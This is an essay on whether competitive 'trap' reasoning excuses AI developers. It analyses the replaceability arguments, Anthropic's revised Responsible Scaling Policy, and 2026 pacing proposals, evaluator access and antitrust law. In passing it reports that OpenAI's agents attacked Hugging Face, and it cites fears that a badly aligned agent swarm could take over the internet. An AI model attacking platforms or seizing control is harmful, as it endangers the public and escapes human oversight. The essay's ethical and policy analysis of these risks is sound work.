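Nixon could give up biological weapons because he still had nuclear ones. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. He thinks that even a country with a large lead in AI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every warhead, so it could not safely invade. If he is right, holding back alone would hurt the United States or China less than the usual payoff table implies. His argument does not cover other losses a government might fear, such as a weaker economy or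 the mass subversion he expects AI to make easier. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government convinced that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might still race or attack, even if Fearon is right.

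## Whether being caught in a trap excuses the individual

A government or company that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may race out of fear. People who call AI competition a trap often assume that because fear explains the decision, it also excuses it, but these are separate questions.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin distinguished two replies to an accusation. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Suppose a developer releases a model after two weeks of safety tests, although its engineers wanted two months. If the chief executive replies that a rival released a model the week before, she has only explained the release. If she says that waiting would have let a less careful company take the market and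 made everyone less safe, she is justifying the release, and outsiders can ask for evidence about the rival. If she says that the company had no choice, she is offering an excuse, and outsiders can ask what else it could have done.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Philosophers call this defence the replaceability argument. For a developer A, the steps are:

1. If A does not build a dangerous system, another developer will.
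2. The other developer will build it just as soon, and its system will be just as dangerous.
3. So the danger is the same whether or not A builds the system.
4. Nobody is responsible for a harm that would have been the same without them.
5. So A is not responsible for the danger.

Whether a substitute exists depends on who A is. An engineer who turns down a job at a famous AI company can be fairly sure that someone else will take it, but economists would not expect the replacement to be complete. Employers have to raise pay slightly to fill the gap, so they hire slightly fewer people. If a 1% rise in pay cuts the number of engineers that employers want by *d* percent and raises the number willing to do the work by *s* percent, each refusal lowers employment by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a job. With *d* at 0.5 and *s* at 1.5, each refusal removes a quarter of a job. If the skill is rare and *s* is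 only 0.5, each refusal removes half a job.

Few companies can replace a leading AI developer, because few can afford the chips and data centres. Most of those that can are already racing, so they would have built their own systems anyway. The effect of one developer leaving therefore depends on how the others would then behave. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, they would take slightly more care.

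The substitute also has to be as fast. If the next company would take six months longer to build the system, A's refusal gives researchers six more months to look for safeguards and legislators six more months to pass a law.

AI companies themselves reject the claim that the substitute would be just as dangerous. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, developers are not interchangeable, and none can excuse itself by saying that its choices make no difference.

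Anthropic's defence is therefore a justification, which is that a worse company would otherwise take its place. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do the research with greater zeal. Williams expected utilitarians to tell George to accept, and he thought this advice gave too little weight to what George stands for. Whether or not Williams was right, George does some good by accepting only because he will work less zealously than the other man. A company that enters the AI race to be more careful than its rivals, and then works as fast as it can, does not slow the research down. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

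The justification could fail even if A is more careful than B. Suppose a system built by A has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and one built by B has a 20% chance. If the two companies are equally likely to finish first, the risk is 15%, compared with 20% if A had stayed out. But each company also hurries because of the other. If the rivalry adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each company's system, A has made the world more dangerous by entering.

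The argument's popularity is also suspicious. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, said that AI companies keep building partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). At most one company can be the most responsible, so if several justify racing this way, most of them are wrong.

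### Harm without a culprit

Even if a substitute exists and would be exactly as fast and as dangerous, the argument still depends on the moral claim that nobody is responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. Jonathan Glover attacked a similar claim in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about this, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has harmed anyone noticeably, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

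In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered harms that would have happened anyway. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for the killing. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

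AI companies could easily be in the gunmen's position. Suppose that five companies sell models, that any one of the models would give a terrorist all the technical help he needs, and that this help raises the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though the five together add the whole percentage point.

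Defenders of the argument can reply that refusing to fire saves nobody if the other gunman fires anyway. Parfit agreed that it sometimes matters who else will act. In one of his cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to lift them out. Three are ready, and someone else will join them if you don't. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people. Parfit thought you should save the ten, because the miners will be safe without you. In 2014, William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers, arguing that someone might do more good by taking a well-paid but morally controversial job and giving the money away, partly because another person would otherwise do the job.

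But the reasoning must apply to benefits as well as harms. If someone else would have built A's system, someone else would also have discovered the medicines that it helps to find. A company that takes credit for the medicines but blames competition for the danger is treating itself as replaceable only when the outcome is bad. The miners' case also implies that a replaceable person should do something more useful, which weakens the argument of an engineer who cites replaceability as a reason to stay.

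### Complicity and duress

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown. Kutz held every airman accountable because each intentionally joined in what they did together. On this view, an engineer can't escape responsibility for a reckless project by pointing out that a thousand colleagues worked on it too.

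The argument applies less well to competing companies. The airmen shared a plan, while OpenAI and Anthropic would each like to see the other fall behind. Calling an investor or a chip supplier complicit in one company's actions is easier than calling a company complicit in its rival's. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the degree of complicity depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, how central the contribution is and how much the contributor knows. They also think that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right choice overall, as when aid workers feed refugees in a camp that an armed group controls.

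Criminal law sets strict conditions for excusing someone who acted under pressure. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their laws, a defendant can plead duress only if someone used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The defence is unavailable to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where such threats were likely. Courts have traditionally also required the threat to be imminent. An AI company meets almost none of these conditions, because its competitors threaten to take its customers, which is lawful, and its founders chose to enter a race they knew was under way.

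Judges have been reluctant to excuse killing even under a far worse threat. In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed Muslim men from Srebrenica. He said that he had refused at first and that his commander told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. In 1997 the appeals judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three to two, that duress could reduce such a soldier's sentence but could not clear him. Erdemović eventually received five years instead of ten. Antonio Cassese, who dissented, thought it mattered that the men would have died whether or not Erdemović fired. So the replaceability argument has some standing in law, but Cassese considered it only alongside a credible threat of death, while an executive who slows down risks a lower share price or losing a job.

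A government might say that its situation is closer to Erdemović's, because it fears that a hostile power will use AI to dominate its people. This is best understood as a claim to be choosing the lesser evil, which is a justification rather than an excuse. A government that makes this claim should give its citizens evidence about the rival.

### What a trapped company still owes

Even if a company really is in a trap, where slowing down alone would ruin it and make nobody safer, that excuses only its failure to slow down alone. It could still do several other things, most of which would put it at little or no disadvantage to its rivals.

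A company caught in the trap can press for an agreement. Lobbying for a rule that binds everyone takes money and political favours, but it does not put the company behind its competitors, because they have to obey the rule too.

A company caught in a trap can make a conditional commitment that binds it only if named rivals make the same commitment. *Coordinated Pausing*, written before any of the 2026 statements, describes a scheme in which one developer's discovery of dangerous capabilities would lead the others to pause. A company could announce now which version of such a scheme it would sign.

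A company can be open about the danger. It may lose some customers and investors by doing so, but rivals and legislators can't respond to a risk they don't know about. Some of this openness will soon be compulsory for the biggest companies. Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to describe the risks of their business in a prospectus before they sell shares to the public.

It can refrain from lobbying against common rules. This saves money, so competition is no excuse at all for doing otherwise.

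A company caught in a trap can still avoid raising the pace, because fear of falling behind gives it a reason to match its rivals but not to outrun them. If two companies each match what the other spent on its last model, spending stays level. If each adds 10% each time to be safe, spending is about 2.6 times as high after ten rounds. A company that sets a new record every few months therefore can't blame all of its speed on its rivals.

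Finally, a company can announce in advance how much danger would make it stop, whatever its rivals do. Parfit considered it an error in moral reasoning to ignore tiny chances when a great many people are at risk. If a company adds one hundredth of a percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, it is responsible for 800,000 expected deaths. Competitive pressure might excuse imposing some risk on strangers, but it would be hard to find a principle that excuses imposing unlimited risk. Setting the limit early matters because each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so a company that decides model by model may never find a natural place to stop.

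Being caught in a trap can also add to a company's duties. If a beam has fallen on someone and one passer-by could lift it, she should. If lifting it takes four people, no single passer-by has a duty to lift it, because none can, but each should call the others over, say that she is ready and take hold of one end. The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2013) calls these collectivization duties, meaning duties to help form a group that can do what its members cannot do separately. An AI company that thinks it could safely slow down alone has only to do so, but one that says no company can has to help organise the others, which is more work.

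Describing the trap also rules out some excuses. An executive who has signed a statement about the danger can't plead ignorance if AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas one who honestly and reasonably believed it was safe can. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people who take part in a harmful system share a responsibility to change it, even where nobody deserves blame, and that those with more power over the system bear more of that responsibility. By that standard, a chief executive who can call the heads of the other companies has much more responsibility than a new engineer.

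The passer-by can stop shouting if the street is empty, and a company that had tried every way of reaching an agreement would have met its duty to seek one. It would still have its other duties, including the duty to stop at the announced level of danger.

### How people use the reasoning

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid guilt when they act against their own moral standards. He described eight forms of it in a 1999 article, and several match things people say about AI. Moral justification presents a harmful act as serving a good cause, such as keeping AI out of worse hands. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, such as a rival's safety record. Displacement of responsibility attributes the decision to someone else, such as the market or Beijing, and diffusion of responsibility spreads it over a group until nobody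 seems to have made it.

Bandura had tested diffusion of responsibility in an experiment with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, published in 1975. Students supervised a decision-making group and punished mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment with other supervisors than when each was personally responsible. Bandura later worked with Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo (2005) to question staff at American prisons that carry out death sentences. The executioners accepted morally disengaged reasoning more than the staff who comforted the families did. The study can't show whether the work led them to think that way or attracted people who already did.

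Bandura's theory describes how a reason can ease the conscience of the person who holds it, but the reason may still be true. A company that compares itself with a careless rival, for example, may well be more careful. So critics who point out that the trap description eases people's consciences also have to look at what people do once they accept it. Someone who is troubled by the trap should be working on the duties above, while someone who has used it to stop feeling responsible will tend to neglect them, including those that require no sacrifice.

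When Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, fear of rivals gives people a reason to race and also makes them feel better about racing.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic now cites the trap in its own safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without first putting in place measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. In the *Responsible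 Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says the change was "driven by a collective action problem".

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces the history of its escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and committed it to making a case for regulation to the US government. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not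 match them, whereas under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic used to say it would need security capable of stopping state-level thieves once its models could dramatically speed up AI research. It now only recommends that standard for the industry. The company kept its existing protections against people with little training who want help making chemical or biological weapons.

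Anthropic gave its competitive reason in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This is a justification in Austin's sense, since Anthropic claims that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But the company also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", and a duress defence based on a threat the defendant expected to receive later would be unlikely to succeed. It is still reasonable for Anthropic to plan for the situation it forecasts, and the company can be held accountable if the forecast turns out wrong.

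The other reasons do not depend on rivals. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Washington had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards may be beyond any single company. According to a RAND report, the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause.

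Critics were not persuaded. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic's competitors would then become less careful partly because Anthropic expected them to.

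Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They concede that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have led others to address the collective-action problem, and that a published report of high risk will not attract the same attention if the company is going ahead anyway.

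The new policy meets some of the duties that a trap leaves in place. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
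| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic currently defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The first commitment follows from the logic of the trap, because a company with a long lead can slow down without falling behind and has no excuse not to. The second is conditional, but it is hard for a rival to accept, because a single careless competitor can prevent it from taking effect and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. A rival that improved its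 safeguards could not be sure that Anthropic would respond. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The policy also has rules for an argument much like replaceability. Anthropic calls it marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible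 for the policy. The company also promises to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the example of the five companies and the terrorist, that would mean reporting the full percentage point as well as the marginal contribution of zero.

These rules make the argument harder to use and easier to check, which is more than most companies have done. They set no level of absolute risk that would rule the argument out. Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's efforts to seek common rules "lag behind what its own logic suggests", though they acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult. A company that drops a promise on the grounds that only regulation can solve the problem has a strong reason to spend heavily on getting that regulation.

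Amodei's November essay contains something like a new promise to stop. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the commitments in the appendix, this promise does not depend on having a lead, but it does depend on a very general belief. The old pledge required a pause if even one model lacked adequate safeguards, whereas under the new promise Amodei could conclude that a particular model was unsafe and still believe that a safe one was possible. Competitors and regulators also could not tell whether the condition had been met, because nobody outside the company can observe the belief.

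### Leaving and staying

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still owned part of OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

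Anthropic can presumably hire someone else to train models in Coxon's place, so his absence may slow the company very little. But Glover pointed out that an act that seems to make no difference can still influence what others do. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him, and two senior colleagues supported parts of it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, as Nolan reports. He added that the company had no plan yet for making sure superintelligence does what people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be.

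Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and the replaceability argument may support them better than it would have supported Coxon. If Coxon had stayed to train models, someone else would have done the work about as well. If Hubinger left, his successor might worry less about the danger, and the safety research might suffer. George faced the same choice, but Hubinger's is easier to defend because his work is meant to make the systems safer. However, the presence of respected safety researchers also helps a company reassure regulators and attract recruits. Staying is easier to defend if the researcher also tells the public, as Hubinger did, that the company does not have a plan.

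## What followed when AI developers described the trap in 2026

Evan Hubinger was one of many people at AI companies who spoke publicly about the danger in the second half of 2026. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement about the pressure not to slow down alone, and in September the heads of four leading developers agreed that the industry should slow down. Rivals, governments and paying customers reacted, and their reactions are the closest thing so far to a test of whether describing the trap helps or hinders coordination.

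If calling AI competition a trap helps coordination, rivals would answer a public admission with matching offers, and outsiders would soon be able to check whether the companies keep them. Companies that accept the description would hold back more than companies that reject it. If the critics are right, companies would keep releasing models as fast as before while blaming the competition, and would weaken their promises when the time came to keep them. Governments would treat talk of a race as a reason to speed up.

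Five months is a short time to judge either claim. The naval powers signed a treaty within three months of Charles Evans Hughes's speech, but the ABM Treaty came almost five years after McNamara's. The employee statement also came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so some of what the companies did next was a response to that accident.

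### An offer that a rival matched

In June, Anthropic had already suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

The July statement was not much more specific, since it called for pacing tools but did not specify when anyone should use them. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some of the signatories agreed on little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred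 a planned approach to a panicked one.

John Schulman signed the statement to help create common knowledge, and in a narrow sense it did, because each signatory learned that a thousand others wanted a brake to exist. But signatories did not learn which companies would use the brake, at what level of danger, or in return for what. A company in an assurance game needs to know what its rival will do, and it can learn only a little about that from a list of the rival's employees who signed.

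In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addressed part of this gap. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, and suggests that domestic rules may be a better place to start than an international deal.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been helping to build its own successors since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would try. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce those risks.

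His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which he said would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as the two sides can verify compliance.

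The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and said safety concerns would delay its public offering. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support but made no comparable commitment.

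Altman's reply is the best evidence for the hopeful claim in this period. Amodei made a specific promise and asked others to do the same, and his closest rival matched it. But the promise covered only the step that demands least of a company, because an evaluator who watches a training run does not slow it down. Amodei believes that safety practices can benefit the companies that adopt them, since he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If having an evaluator helps a company hire, the company might adopt one without any thought of escaping a trap. The second step would have required a sacrifice, and the four men offered only general agreement on it.

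Martin thought that the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He also described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. AI shares fell in the days after the essay, which gave the companies another reason to be wary of caution. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on 19 November.

Dave Karpf objected to letting the industry set its own pace at all. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry's own funders pay them well, they will depend on the people they assess. He compared the arrangement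 to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. His argument is compatible with the trap description but not with the companies' remedy. If he is right, evaluators will go easy on their hosts.

### What the two governments did

President Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins, which is plainly race-to-win rhetoric. Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Critics who expected governments to treat a call for restraint as a move in the race can reasonably cite both reactions as evidence.

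Beijing had some grounds for its view. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in his November essay. China would therefore face the chip controls whether or not it cooperated. It might still gain from a safer world, but that is a weak incentive for a government that already suspects a trick.

Two weeks after the essay, both governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios and Reuters reported that China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the Associated Press, Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The reporting channel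 lets each side warn the other about an accident but does not restrict AI development. Still, governments that have started to report accidents may find it easier to discuss their causes.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and that Trump described it as "morally binding".

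Neither the channel nor the Accord required the president to accept that anyone was in a trap. Meta also signed, although Mark Zuckerberg had publicly doubted that the industry needed to slow down together. Parties can therefore reach weak agreements without all accepting that they are in a trap, which counts against the strongest form of the hopeful claim. It is harder to tell whether they could agree to limit speed without that shared view, because no government has yet tried to negotiate such a limit.

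### What the evaluators are allowed to see

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside organisations access that autumn, on quite different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through the terms.

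| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR researchers, at the highest of three tiers | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of its own risk assessors | Some of the models, code, training data and monitoring systems that its researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before serious talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
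| Publishing | Anthropic cannot block a report but can ask METR to remove narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded they fell short of what Altman had promised.

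He also noticed that OpenAI tied the programme to the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's commitment under the Accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The Accord asks for much less than employee-like access. A weak shared agreement can apparently give a company a respectable reason to do less than it had promised on its own.

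Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise, although Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because even a well-intentioned company has trade secrets to protect. The number of researchers is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but the comparison is sound.

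Others doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR receives money from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article adds that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.

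METR's behaviour so far does not support the prediction that evaluators friendly to a developer will report findings that favour it. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed researchers. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

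The project began before the September essay, so it is an example of an older kind of cooperation. It still shows what outsiders can learn from close access and what a company will withhold. Anthropic removed some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that they were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Arms-control negotiators faced the same problem with inspections, which could also expose secrets. McCandlish may be right that publishing the findings would have sped up the race, but their removal means outsiders must take some of the most important evidence on trust.

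The embedded evaluators may make outsiders much more likely to catch a broken promise. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed with each other on any limit, so the evaluators can only check whether each company keeps its own promises, and the penalty for breaking one is bad publicity.

### Why testing together is safer than slowing together

Amodei said that his second step needed legal help because American competition law treats the two kinds of cooperation he had in mind very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without this weighing.

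Suppose companies A and B test whether each other's models would help with biological weapons, and share the results. Each remains free to release what it likes, and customers may get safer products. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, which a 1984 statute tells courts to do for joint research ventures. Now suppose A and B agree that neither will release a stronger model before March. This looks like an agreement to limit output, because it restricts what they offer customers. If a court treated the agreement as illegal *per se*, it would not consider their reason for making it, even an excellent one.

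Safety has failed before as a legal justification for limiting competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

Antitrust law can also apply to an offer that nobody accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to set out the company's terms for ending a price war with its main rival. A public promise to slow down if named rivals do the same is similar in form. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", and calls a coordinated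 pause the sharpest case of the antitrust problem. The conditional commitment that defenders of the trap description recommend is therefore legally risky.

Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from testing together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefit is clear. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could say in advance that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all, because the courts protect joint lobbying even for laws that would reduce competition.

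On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four customers who between them subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They say the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which made the subscriptions worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* quotes the filing's claim that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The customers want an injunction and treble damages, three times the loss that a jury finds.

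Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, shows how the plaintiffs built their complaint from public remarks, without leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent.

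Lehane's remark is also evidence about the hopeful claim, because if the three companies had been working together for weeks by 15 September, some of their cooperation came before Amodei's public offer. Either the July statement or the Hugging Face attack may have made that cooperation easier to begin, but the public record does not show which.

The suit may well fail. Endorsing a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement, and nobody named a speed or a date. The companies could also point out that they did not slow down. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes of each other, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on an anonymous site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Critics use the same evidence to call the talk of pacing empty.

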